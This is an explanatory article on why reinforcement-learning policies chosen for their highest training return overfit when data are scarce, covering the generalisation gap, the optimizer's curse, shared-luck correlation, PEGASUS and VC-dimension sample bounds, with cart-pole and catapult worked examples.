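# Overfitting of return-maximising reinforcement-learning policies when training data is scarce

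## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning policy to overfit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to play Atari games, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in fusion experiments (Biedenkapp, *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The program learns a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy overfits when its good training score comes partly from fitting chance features of its training experience, so that the score drops in fresh runs of the same task. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit the noise in its labelled examples along with the pattern. Scarce data make the problem worse because luck doesn't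 average out over a few runs.

### A pole, a cart and five episodes

In a standard teaching example, a controller must keep a pole upright on a cart, to which it is hinged, by choosing between two actions: pushing the cart left or right along a track. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for the current version, describes the state of the system with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every time step earns a reward of +1. An episode, or one full run of the task, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, so here it equals the number of steps, 500 at most.

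The simulator sets each of the four numbers in the start state at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and after that the physics is deterministic. Unless the policy picks actions at random, the start state determines the rest of the episode.

The learner chooses from a policy class, the set of policies open to it. One small class contains rules of the form "push right if a weighted sum of the four numbers is positive", with a different policy for each choice of weights. A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights gives a far more flexible class, with many more behaviours in it. (One network can even supply two policies. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained networks on Miner, a game from the Procgen suite of computer-generated levels. Drawing actions from the network's probabilities earned 5.93 on new levels. Always taking the single most probable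 action earned 0.60, less than the 1.17 of purely random play.)

Suppose an engineer has five recorded episodes, and therefore five start states, and wants the best controller they can support. With a simulator, the engineer can run every candidate from the same five starts and compare their average returns. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) turned this into a general method by fixing the start states and all the random numbers in advance, then reusing them to score each policy. Without a simulator, comparing candidates is harder because the recordings show only what the policy that made them did.

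### True return, empirical return and the gap

Write ξ for everything in an episode that the policy does not control: the start state, any later chance events, the game level if there is one. Write R(π, ξ) for the return that policy π earns under ξ. The true return of π is its average over everything that might happen,

V(π) = E[R(π, ξ)],

and its empirical return is the average over the n episodes in hand,

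V̂(π) = (1/n) · [R(π, ξ₁) + … + R(π, ξₙ)].

For the engineer, n = 5. Return maximisation means choosing from the class Π the policy with the highest empirical return:

π̂ = the policy in Π that maximises V̂(π).

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem in much the same way, with a budget of n episodes. The generalisation gap is then

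gap = V̂(π̂) − V(π̂).

A positive gap means that the training score overstates performance. V̂ is right on average for a policy fixed before anyone saw the data, but it can be too high on average for the policy the learner chose, because the learner chose it for its high score and part of that score may be luck. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

Experimenters cannot compute V exactly in most tasks, so they estimate it on held-out episodes. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) subtract the average return over 100 test seeds from the average over the training seeds, and define overfitting as a large difference between the two. A seed is the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, and so determines the start state.

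### A large gap is not the same as a bad choice

An engineer might care less about the overstatement than about whether a better controller was available. Ng and Jordan state the aim that way: find a policy whose true return is close to the highest in the class. Call the best policy π*. The loss against it is

loss = V(π*) − V(π̂).

The gap and the loss can differ greatly, as in the following two invented cart-pole cases. Each has five training starts and a class of two policies.

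| | Chosen policy, V̂ and V | Best policy, V̂ and V | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 490 and 300 | 310 and 310 | 190 | 10 |
| Second case | 305 and 300 | 304 and 451 | 5 | 151 |

In the first case, the chosen policy happened to suit the five training starts. Its score was badly inflated, but choosing it lost the engineer only 10 steps. In the second case, the best policy balances the pole for all 500 steps from 90 percent of starts and drops it after 10 steps from the rest, so its true return is 451. Two of the five training starts were bad ones, which lowered its average to 304, and a mediocre but consistent policy beat it by one step. Two or more bad starts out of five will occur in about 8 percent of data sets. The second learner hardly overfitted by the definition of Zhang and colleagues, even though its choice lost fifteen times as many steps as the first learner's.

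A line of algebra connects the two quantities:

loss = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + gap.

In the second case, the loss is 147 − 1 + 5 = 151. The middle bracket can't be positive if the learner found the policy with the highest empirical return. So the loss can exceed the gap by at most the amount by which the training episodes understate the best policy's return. That understatement averages zero over possible data sets because π* does not depend on the data. The average loss is therefore no larger than the average gap, although the loss can exceed the gap on any single data set.

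The gap alone is a poor measure of a policy's quality. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and they recommend judging by test performance first. In Keshari's results on Heist, another Procgen game, policies that always took the most probable action had a gap of just 0.71 after 8 million steps of training, but they scored below random play on both training and new levels.

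The gap between training and test scores may still be worth reporting. Kirk and colleagues argue that someone moving to an unfamiliar task may prefer an algorithm with a lower test score but a much smaller gap, because its training score is a better predictor of its performance after deployment.

### Two meanings of "new"

Everything so far depends on how a policy performs in new episodes, which can be new in two ways. Suppose random gusts of wind also push the cart. A new episode might begin from one of the five training starts with different gusts, so that only the chance events differ. Or it might begin from a sixth start, or with a heavier pole, so that the situation itself is new. A policy can handle any gusts when it begins from the five training starts and still fail from the sixth.

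Researchers differ on where to draw the line between new samples from the same environment and a changed environment. Zhang and colleagues call it within-task generalisation when the same simulator produces the test episodes, even from new start states, and out-of-task generalisation when the simulator's settings change. Wang and colleagues separate "intrinsic" error, due to chance in a finite sample, from "external" error, due to a changed environment. They count new game levels as mostly external, even when the same generator produced the training levels. Kirk and colleagues use "context" for whatever stays fixed during an episode and identifies the situation, such as a level seed or a physical parameter, and treat randomness in the dynamics separately. None of these labels is wrong, but a reported gap between training and test performance is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter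 varied.

A simulator can vary the physics as easily as the start state. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses a cart-pole task with a default pushing force of 10, pole length of 0.5 and pole mass of 0.1. A randomised version draws the force from 5 to 15, the length from 0.25 to 0.75 and the mass from 0.05 to 0.5 at every reset. Redrawing such settings during training, so that the policy meets a range of conditions, is called domain randomisation.

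Some learners must choose a policy using only a fixed batch of data, the setting of *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Joseph, Velez and Roy, 2018). Others can run their current policy and collect new episodes as they improve. These learners can still overfit, because the new episodes may all come from the same few situations.

### Failures that resemble overfitting

A controller can also perform badly because the reward is wrong, which is a separate problem from chance in the sample. The standard cart-pole reward is +1 per step, whether the cart is in the middle of the track or about to run off the end. *SMARLA* (2023), which presents a safety monitor for trained agents, counts any episode in which the cart passes 2.4 units as unsafe, whatever reward it has accumulated. Under the standard reward, a policy that runs off the track at step 480 scores higher than one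 that stays central and drops the pole at step 400. More episodes would not change that ranking, because the fault is in V rather than in the estimate of it. Fixing it requires a different reward. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) uses cos²(πx/2L), where x is the cart's position and L the track length in the paper's notation, so that a step at the centre earns 1 and a step at the edge earns 0, with −100 for the final step.

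Or the test may come from a different source than the training data. If V′ is the true return under the test conditions, the drop from training to test splits into two parts, following Wang and colleagues:

V̂(π̂) − V′(π̂) = [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] + [V(π̂) − V′(π̂)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which tends to shrink with more data from the training source. The second is the drop in performance caused by the shift, which can remain however large the sample is. Packer and colleagues measured something close to this drop. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded in about 71 percent of episodes when training and test drew their physics from the same ranges, averaged over six tasks. Its combined score for three pairings in which training and test physics differed was about 48 percent.

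Published work often uses "overfitting" both for a policy that fails because it had too few training environments and for one that fails because the test environments are different in kind. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO did well on its training environments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and much worse on test environments with slightly different dynamics, and describes this as overfitting. It may be, but the change in physics would also produce that drop. Testing the policy on new environments from the training source would separate the two causes.

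The gap can also fail to reveal a distribution shift. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) examines methods that generate their own training levels. Their policies tended to do well on those levels but poorly on both the reference training set and the test set, so the gap between the two sets was small.

The last possibility is that the optimiser never found a good policy. Packer and colleagues combined the A2C algorithm with EPOpt, which trains on the episodes with the lowest rewards. With a feed-forward network, this combination succeeded on average in 2.5 percent of episodes in its training environments, compared with 78 percent for A2C alone. In the algebra above, the middle bracket is positive in this case because a policy with a higher empirical return existed but the optimiser didn't find it. Low training scores distinguish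 this failure from overfitting, which typically produces high ones.

### Why steps are the wrong unit

Reinforcement-learning papers usually state the amount of training in time steps. The standard Procgen protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, runs for 25 million steps, all on the same 200 levels. For predicting how the policy will do on a new level, the sample size is much closer to 200 than to 25 million.

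Part of the reason is that consecutive states in an episode resemble each other, which, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, leaves a smaller effective data set than the volume of training suggests. Repetition of whole situations matters more. Take one fixed policy and score it on m independent situations with k independent episodes in each. The variance of its average score is

σ_S²/m + σ_E²/(mk),

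where σ_S is the spread of its expected return between situations and σ_E the spread between episodes within a situation. Replaying situations raises k, and k appears only in the second term. If both spreads are 100, then 5,000 episodes spread over five situations leave a standard error of about 45, while 5,000 episodes in 5,000 situations bring it down to 2.

Keshari's longer Heist runs show the pattern in trained networks. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, policies that sampled their actions earned 6.94 on the training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels they earned 3.00, against 3.15 for random play. Training produced no measurable skill on new levels, as one would expect if the networks had partly memorised the training levels. These runs also used more parallel simulators than the 8-million-step runs, so the step count was not the only difference between them.

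In the plain cart-pole task, a deterministic policy rerun from the same start produces an identical episode, so the second run adds nothing to the estimate of V. A learner that is still exploring does gain something from the repeat, because different pushes lead to different states. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw no overfitting when they trained cart-pole controllers on the four state numbers for 10,000 episodes, using between 1 and 100 start seeds. They did see clear overfitting when the controller received an image of the cart instead.

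## Why is the highest training return usually too high?

The selection bias in the cart-pole engineer's top score arises even when every candidate's score is unbiased, and it doesn't come from a faulty simulator or a mistake.

### The maximum of fair estimates

The score V̂(π) is a fair estimate of the true return V(π) if E[V̂(π)] = V(π) for any policy π fixed in advance, where the expectation is over possible data sets. The policy π* has the highest true return, and π̂ has the highest score.

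1. On every data set, V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*), because π̂ has the highest score in the class and π* belongs to the class.
2. What holds on every data set also holds on average, so E[V̂(π̂)] ≥ E[V̂(π*)].
3. The choice of π* doesn't depend on the data, so its score is fair: E[V̂(π*)] = V(π*).

Together these give

E[max V̂(π)] ≥ max V(π).

The expected maximum of the return estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. If the estimates are unbiased, the latter is V(π*), the true return of the best policy. On every data set, V(π*) is at least V(π̂), the true return of the policy with the highest estimate. That policy's estimated return is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true return.

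Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives essentially this proof in three lines, with no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or whether the errors of different policies are related. Van Hasselt's *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) adds that the bias is zero exactly when every truly best policy has the top score with probability one. The bias is therefore positive if luck can ever put a worse policy ahead.

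A small example from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) helps to show how choosing the higher of two unbiased scores produces an overestimate. Two policies have the same true return. Each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 10 steps, independently of the other. Both scores are too low on a quarter of data sets. On the other three quarters, at least one is too high, and the engineer picks a policy whose score is too high. The chosen policy's score is therefore too high by an average of ¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5 steps.

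If ties are settled by a coin toss, each policy's score is on average 5 steps too high on the data sets where it wins and 5 steps too low on those where it loses. These errors average to zero over all data sets, but the engineer quotes a policy's score only when it wins, so the quoted score is 5 steps too high on average.

### Ten policies, then a thousand

How large is the bias? Take K policies, each with a true return of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 from episode to episode, and run each for N independent episodes. Every score then has a standard deviation of 1/√N. If the scores are roughly normal, the winner's expected score is

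κ_K / √N,

where κ_K is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

We then add one better policy, with a true return of 0.3 and the same standard deviation. The table shows how often this policy has the highest training return, and how much return the learner loses on average by not choosing it.

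| Episodes per policy (N) | Worthless policies (K) | Winner's expected score before the good policy is added | Chance of picking the good policy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.49 | 31% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.5% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.15 | 90% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 41% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

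Suppose one policy has an expected return of 0.3 and a thousand others have an expected return of 0. With ten episodes per policy, the good policy almost never has the highest average return, because its average is typically around 0.3 while the highest among the others is about 1. With a thousand episodes per policy, the highest among the others is only about 0.1, which is below the good policy's 0.3.

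More policies do less damage here than one might expect. Going from ten to a thousand roughly doubles the inflation, and 44 episodes per policy instead of 10 would bring it back to where it was. (Each extra policy still needs its own episodes in this set-up, so the total bill grows much faster.)

That slow growth depends on the errors being normal. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise gives nothing. The standard deviation is again about 1, and the true return is 0.01. With a thousand policies and ten episodes each, at least one policy receives the reward on 63 percent of data sets, and a single reward raises a policy's average to 10. The expected highest average is then about 6.3, six times the figure for normal errors. Van Hasselt quotes an upper bound that holds for any error distribution, which is about 10 in this example. Tasks with rare,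 large rewards may be closer to this example than to the normal case.

### When the inflation does harm

In the first version of the example, before the good policy was added, the learner's choice lost it nothing because all K policies were equally worthless. The only error was that the score of 1.02 was too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, emphasises that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be perfectly sensible.

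The average gap splits into these two parts:

gap = [V̂(π̂) − V(π*)] + [V(π*) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the winning score exceeds the best true return available. The second is the loss. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same identity for experiments that compare treatments, and point out that the loss depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its score. Noise causes a loss when it makes a worse policy rank first. If it adds the same error to every score, or changes the order only among policies of equal value, the winning score is inflated but the learner still gets a policy as good as any it could have chosen.

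The harm is greatest when the options' true values differ by an intermediate amount. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1. In their figures, as corrected in 2007, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 when Δ = 0, 0.54 when Δ = 1 and 0.07 when Δ = 3. The chance of choosing the option with true value Δ rises from 33 to 73 to 98 percent.

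The score is most inflated at Δ = 0, but the average loss there is zero because the choice makes no difference. At Δ = 1 the average loss is at least 0.27, since mistakes happen 27 percent of the time and the loss from each is at least 1. At Δ = 3 each mistake causes a larger loss, but mistakes are so rare that the average falls to roughly 0.06.

An inflated estimate can mislead decision-makers even when no better policy was available. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated placing refugees in cities, in a setting where no placement policy could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard method, which fits a model to past data and uses it both to choose the placements and to evaluate them, gave estimated gains of around 60 percent. A government relying on that estimate might well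 have paid for a system that didn't raise employment. Part of the inflation came from systematic errors in the fitted model, which the inequality above doesn't cover because it assumes that each estimate is unbiased before selection.

If every score is about equally noisy, picking the highest is still a good way to choose, and correcting that score is a separate problem. Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues recommended picking the highest plain average to keep the loss low whenever the treatments really differed, although other methods often gave a better estimate of the winner's value.

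Unequal noise can make a good policy less likely to win. In the earlier example with ten worthless policies and ten episodes each, reducing the good policy's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 per episode lowers its chance of winning from 31 to about 16 percent. Its average return now stays close to 0.3, so it no longer gets the lucky draws that would sometimes have lifted it above the luckiest worthless policy.

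*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that picking the option with the highest observed value can be unboundedly worse than the best rule, even when the noise is unbiased. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule can be arbitrarily bad compared with the optimal one, and that the same is true if a fixed multiple of each option's standard deviation is subtracted before comparing. These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how much either rule would lose on a given task.

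Policies trained by reinforcement learning differ widely in how much their scores vary. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, changing only the random seed, and played 100 games with every agent. Some agents' scores clustered tightly, while others covered almost the whole range the game allowed. On Q*bert, the A2C algorithm's scores fell into two clumps, and scores near the average of about 2,425 were among the least common. Researchers who train several agents and keep the one with the best test average are running the K-policies experiment with training runs in place of policies. Clary and colleagues warn that this may favour the most variable agent over the best one, but they didn't measure how much it inflated published scores.

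### Shared luck

The table applies when each policy is tested on its own independent episodes. The cart-pole engineer tests every policy on the same five starts, so the errors are correlated. If all five starts happen to be easy, every score goes up.

Split the error in policy k's score into a shared part c and an individual part η_k:

V̂(π_k) = V(π_k) + c + η_k.

The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on who wins, and it averages zero over data sets. Only the individual parts create selection bias. If ρ is the correlation between any two policies' errors, the inflation in the example with equal true returns becomes

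κ_K · √((1 − ρ)/N).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the expected winning score among a thousand policies with ten episodes each is 0.32 instead of 1.02, and the good policy wins 41 percent of the time instead of 1.5 percent. For choosing between policies, this correlation helps as much as ten times the data. That is the statistical reason to reuse the same random numbers for every candidate, as Ng and Jordan did in PEGASUS.

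It helps less with the score itself, because the shared error still has a standard deviation of about 0.3 in this example. On any one data set, the winner's score may be much too high or much too low.

When policies are tested on the same starts, the correlation between their errors depends on how similar the policies are. Two controllers with almost the same weights will do well from the same starts, so their errors will be highly correlated. In a flexible class, one policy may be suited to the first of five training starts and another to the fourth, which leaves their errors almost unrelated. Errors can even be negatively correlated, for example if one controller copes only with poles that begin leaning left and another only with poles that begin leaning right. In the two-policy example with errors of 10 steps, perfect positive correlation reduces the winner's average error from 5 steps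 to zero. Perfect negative correlation raises it to 10, because one of the two scores is then always 10 steps too high.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had a language model write four new versions of its own instructions in each round, score them on a small set of test items, and keep the best one if it beat the current version. Because all four were tested on the same items and compared with the same current version, their measured improvements shared some error. The error specific to each version still made up roughly 44 to 60 percent of the error variance, so sharing reduced the bias but left much of it.

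After many rounds with the same 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The simple formula doesn't describe loops that reuse one test set like this, but the excess still shrinks with more items, as the formula predicts.

### Simulation optimization bias

Robotics researchers meet the same inequality when they train a controller in simulation. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study domain randomisation with a finite number n of "domains", or settings of the physics. They define the simulation optimization bias as

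E[max V̂ₙ(π)] − max V(π),

where V̂ₙ is the average return over the n domains. By the argument above it can't be negative. It corresponds to the first bracket of the gap, the promise compared with the best that any policy could deliver. The loss comes on top.

More domains can't make it worse on average. Muratore and colleagues prove this by rewriting an average over n + 1 domains as an average of smaller averages. For three numbers a, b and c, the mean of all three equals the mean of the three pairwise means, (a + b)/2, (a + c)/2 and (b + c)/2. In general,

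V̂ₙ₊₁(π) = [V̂⁽⁻¹⁾(π) + … + V̂⁽⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾⁾(π)] / (n + 1),

where V̂⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ leaves out domain i and so averages over n domains. Now maximise. On the left, a single policy has to serve all n + 1 domains. If the learner could instead pick a separate policy for each of the smaller averages on the right, it would do at least as well, so

max V̂ₙ₊₁(π) ≤ [max V̂⁽⁻¹⁾(π) + … + max V̂⁽⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾⁾(π)] / (n + 1).

Each leave-one-out set is itself a random sample of n domains, so every term on the right has the expected value E[max V̂ₙ(π)]. Taking expectations gives

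E[max V̂ₙ₊₁(π)] ≤ E[max V̂ₙ(π)].

The best true return doesn't depend on n, so the bias can't rise with n either. One additional domain may still raise the top score on a particular run, and the proof gives no rate of decline for the bias. Deriving a rate requires knowing how rich the policy class is, which bounds for a whole class take into account.

Their illustration is a catapult on another planet. A traveller lands on Venus with probability 0.7 and on Mars otherwise, and is about to be shot straight up. The only thing the traveller controls is the extension θ of the catapult's spring, chosen without knowing which planet it is, and the goal is to fly as low as possible. The height is

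h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg),

where m is the traveller's mass, and the stiffness k, the pre-extension x and the gravity g differ between the planets. An extension of 0.5 metres gives no flight at all on Mars, and 1.5 metres gives none on Venus. With the parameter values that Muratore and colleagues supply, the best compromise is about 1.25 metres, for an average height of 30.1 metres.

A learner with data from only one past landing sets the spring for that planet and expects a height of zero. With that setting, the height actually averages 40 metres over the two planets if the landing was on Venus, and 118 metres if it was on Mars. With two landings, the height the learner expects rises to about 16 metres on average, because the sample sometimes includes both planets. With 30 landings, it is about 29.2 metres, and the bias is 0.91 metres.

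Muratore and colleagues describe the 0.91 metres as how much higher the traveller will fly in reality, but they define it as the difference between the promised height and the best achievable one. The policy's actual flights average about 31.1 metres, which exceeds the best achievable height by almost the same amount, so the full gap between the promised and actual heights is about 1.8 metres. The two differences are typically almost equal when a learner fine-tunes a single smooth setting, because moving θ to suit the sample improves the sample score by about as much as it worsens the true one. With the K worthless policies, by contrast, the whole gap came from inflated sample scores and none of it from worse true performance.

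In any single sample, chance can outweigh the average bias, because the height the learner expects has a standard deviation of about 5 metres and the bias is less than 1. If 24 of the 30 landings were on Venus, the learner expects to fly 22.5 metres but actually averages 31.4, so the training score is too pessimistic. If 18 were, it expects 35.2 metres but averages 31.5. Every spring setting is scored on the same landings, so an unrepresentative mix of planets shifts all the scores near the optimum together.

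A poor optimiser can also cause a larger loss than the bias does. When Muratore and colleagues added a random error to the chosen extension, to imitate an optimiser that stops short of the best setting, the average excess height grew to 4.23 metres. They later used estimates of this kind of loss to decide when to stop training robot controllers.

### Older names for the same bias

Muratore and colleagues took both results from stochastic programming, the study of optimisation when outcomes depend on chance. They credit Hobbs and Hepenstal, who proved in 1989 that optimisation is optimistically biased for linear programs with errors in their coefficients. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved the inequality and the one-way effect of sample size in the form used here. They minimise costs, so their expected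 sample optimum lies below the true optimum and can only rise as the sample grows.

Mak and colleagues attribute the bias to "inside information". A real decision has to hedge against everything that might happen, whereas a decision fitted to a sample only has to suit the outcomes in that sample. With a sample of one, the optimiser can fit the decision to a single known outcome, like the catapult tuned to a single landing. Mak and colleagues also used the bias to judge candidate decisions. Because the sample optimum is too optimistic on average, the gap between it and a candidate's score gives an estimated limit on how much better any other decision could be. They scored both on the same random draws, which made the comparison much less noisy on their four test problems, ranging from positioning vehicles to expanding a telephone network.

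Decision analysts reached the same conclusion by a different route. The winner's curse, an older idea from auctions, is that the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Harrison and March applied this idea to decisions in 1984, as Bastani and colleagues recount, and Smith and Winkler coined the term "optimizer's curse" in 2006 for a single decision-maker comparing noisy estimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explicitly links the optimizer's curse to overfitting in machine learning.

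No correction can make the top score right in every case. van Hasselt cites proofs that no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased for all possible sets of values, even with only two options and normal errors. Smith and Winkler's remedy brings in outside knowledge, in the form of a prior belief about how the options' true values are spread. In the simplest case, true returns vary between policies with variance s² around a mean μ, and scores have independent errors of variance e². The best guess at a policy's true return is then

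μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] · (V̂(π) − μ).

The formula moves all the scores towards the mean, and moves them further when the noise is large compared with the real differences between policies. If all the scores are equally noisy, the highest score falls but the same policy still ranks first. If some scores are noisier, they move further, so a policy with consistent returns may overtake one with erratic returns.

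Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. Hu and Tang estimated its spread from the scores, by subtracting the variation that noise would produce from the observed variation between candidates. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was too large by 5.0 percentage points on average. Shrinking it brought the error to within 0.6 points. But the estimate from a single run was imprecise, so the method worked much better across many runs than it would for an engineer with only one.

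## How much data does a policy class need?

The number of episodes a learner needs depends on how much a policy's score can differ from its true return and on how many policies the learner compares.

### From one policy to 65,536

Suppose every return lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, covers a single policy π that someone fixed before seeing the data. With n independent episodes,

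P(V̂(π) − V(π) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same limit holds for an underestimate of ε or more. With 30 episodes, the right-hand side is 5 percent at ε = 0.22. On at least 95 percent of data sets, then, the score of a fixed policy is less than 0.22 too high.

The inequality doesn't apply to the chosen policy π̂, because the data decide which policy that is. The usual way round this, which Wang and colleagues write out for episode returns, is to limit the error of every policy in the class at once. The limit then holds for whichever one the learner picks. If each of K policies has at most an exp(−2nε²) chance of a large error, the chance that at least one of them has a large error is at most K exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting that total equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

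ε = √(log(K/δ) / 2n).

For K = 65,536 policies, 30 episodes and δ = 0.05, log(K/δ) is about 14.1, so ε = √(14.1/60) ≈ 0.48. With 95 percent confidence, no policy's score exceeds its true return by more than 0.48 of the range of possible returns.

Increasing the number of policies, K, from one to 65,536 only slightly more than doubled the error, because the error depends on K through its logarithm. But an error of 0.48 is almost half the maximum return, and it falls slowly with more data. Halving it takes four times as many episodes, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,800 episodes.

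### Within 2ε of the best

A limit on the errors also limits the loss. If every estimate is within ε of the truth in both directions, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest score. The chosen policy is therefore within 2ε of the best in the class. If the optimiser returns a policy whose score is ε′ below the highest, the bound becomes 2ε + ε′, as *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) shows.

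For the 65,536 policies and 30 episodes, the two-sided ε is 0.50, which guarantees only that the chosen policy falls short of the best by no more than 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound can be tightened a little, because underestimates matter only for π*. Since π* doesn't depend on the data, the much smaller single-policy limit applies to it. The bound then falls to about three quarters of the range, which is still too weak to be useful to an engineer.

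### Counting an infinite class

The cart-pole engineer's class of weighted-sum rules is infinite, so K is infinite and the formula no longer works. Supervised learning solves this problem by counting rules as different only if they behave differently on the data. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) adapted this solution to policies in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*.

In a task with two actions, there are 2ᴺ possible patterns of actions across N situations. A policy class shatters those situations if it contains a policy for every pattern, and its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set of situations it can shatter. For rules that compare a weighted sum with zero, d is the number of weights, so the cart-pole class has d = 4. Once N exceeds d, the class can produce at most (eN/d)ᵈ patterns. On 100 situations, the four-weight rules can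 produce at most about 21 million of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns. The natural logarithm of 21 million is about 17, not much more than the 11 for a class of 65,536 policies.

The amount of data needed is harder to work out in reinforcement learning because different policies reach different states. A labelled example in supervised learning tests every candidate model, but a run of one policy may provide little information about another that soon takes a different action. Kearns and colleagues addressed this with a "trajectory tree". For a problem with two actions, the simulator tries both from the start state, then both from each resulting state, and so on for H steps. Any deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, so one tree gives a return for every policy in the class.

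If two policies earn different returns on a tree, they must have chosen different actions at some node. The number of different score lists that the class can produce on m trees is therefore no larger than the number of action patterns on their m·2ᴴ or so nodes. By the formula above, the logarithm of that number is at most

d · (1 + log(m/d) + H log 2),

which takes the place of log K. It grows in proportion to the VC dimension and the number of steps, and the number of states in the environment doesn't appear at all. (A full proof needs further steps, since the patterns depend on the sample, and these make the constants larger.)

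For the four-weight cart-pole rules with 500-step episodes and 30 trees, the expression comes to about 1,400. Putting this into the union-bound formula and ignoring the larger constants gives roughly 70,000 start states for an error of a tenth of the range, compared with the five the engineer had.

### PEGASUS

A tree with 2⁵⁰⁰ nodes is too large to build, so Kearns and colleagues suggested growing only the branches that the search visits. The PEGASUS method (Ng and Jordan, 2000) stores the same information much more compactly.

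PEGASUS needs a simulator that takes its random numbers as an input. The simulator is a function g(s, a, p) that returns the next state when the policy takes action a in state s and the random number is p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, g can return the first when p ≤ 1/3 and the second otherwise. Most simulators already work this way internally, so the programmer only has to expose the random-number generator.

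A "scenario" is a start state together with a list of random numbers for the steps that follow. Once the learner has drawn m scenarios, every deterministic policy has a fixed return on each of them, so V̂ is a noise-free function of the policy. Any standard optimisation method can then search for its maximum. Ng and Jordan discount the rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so they can stop each run after a finite number of steps with little error.

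Their Theorem 1 covers two actions and a policy class of VC dimension d. It requires a number of scenarios polynomial in d, 1/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ) and the size of the largest reward. With that many, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every policy's score is within ε of its true return, so the 2ε argument applies. Essentially the same result holds for any finite number of actions. As with the trees, the number of scenarios required does not depend on how many states there are or how complicated the physics is.

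The theorem counts scenarios, but a learner may have to run the simulator many times on each. Scoring 65,536 policies on 30 scenarios takes almost two million runs. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, count simulator calls instead. They measure a class by its "spanning capacity", the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can collectively reach at any one time step in any deterministic environment. They prove that the number of calls needed in the worst case is at least proportional to the spanning capacity divided by ε², and that this is enough up to a factor of about H log K.

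The lower limit comes from a case where only one end point holds a reward. If the policies can reach a thousand end points, the learner has to try roughly a thousand of them. But a huge class can have a small spanning capacity. Jia and colleagues give the example of policies that take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. There are as many of these policies as states, yet their spanning capacity is only H + 1, because a run can leave the all-zeros path at no more than H points.

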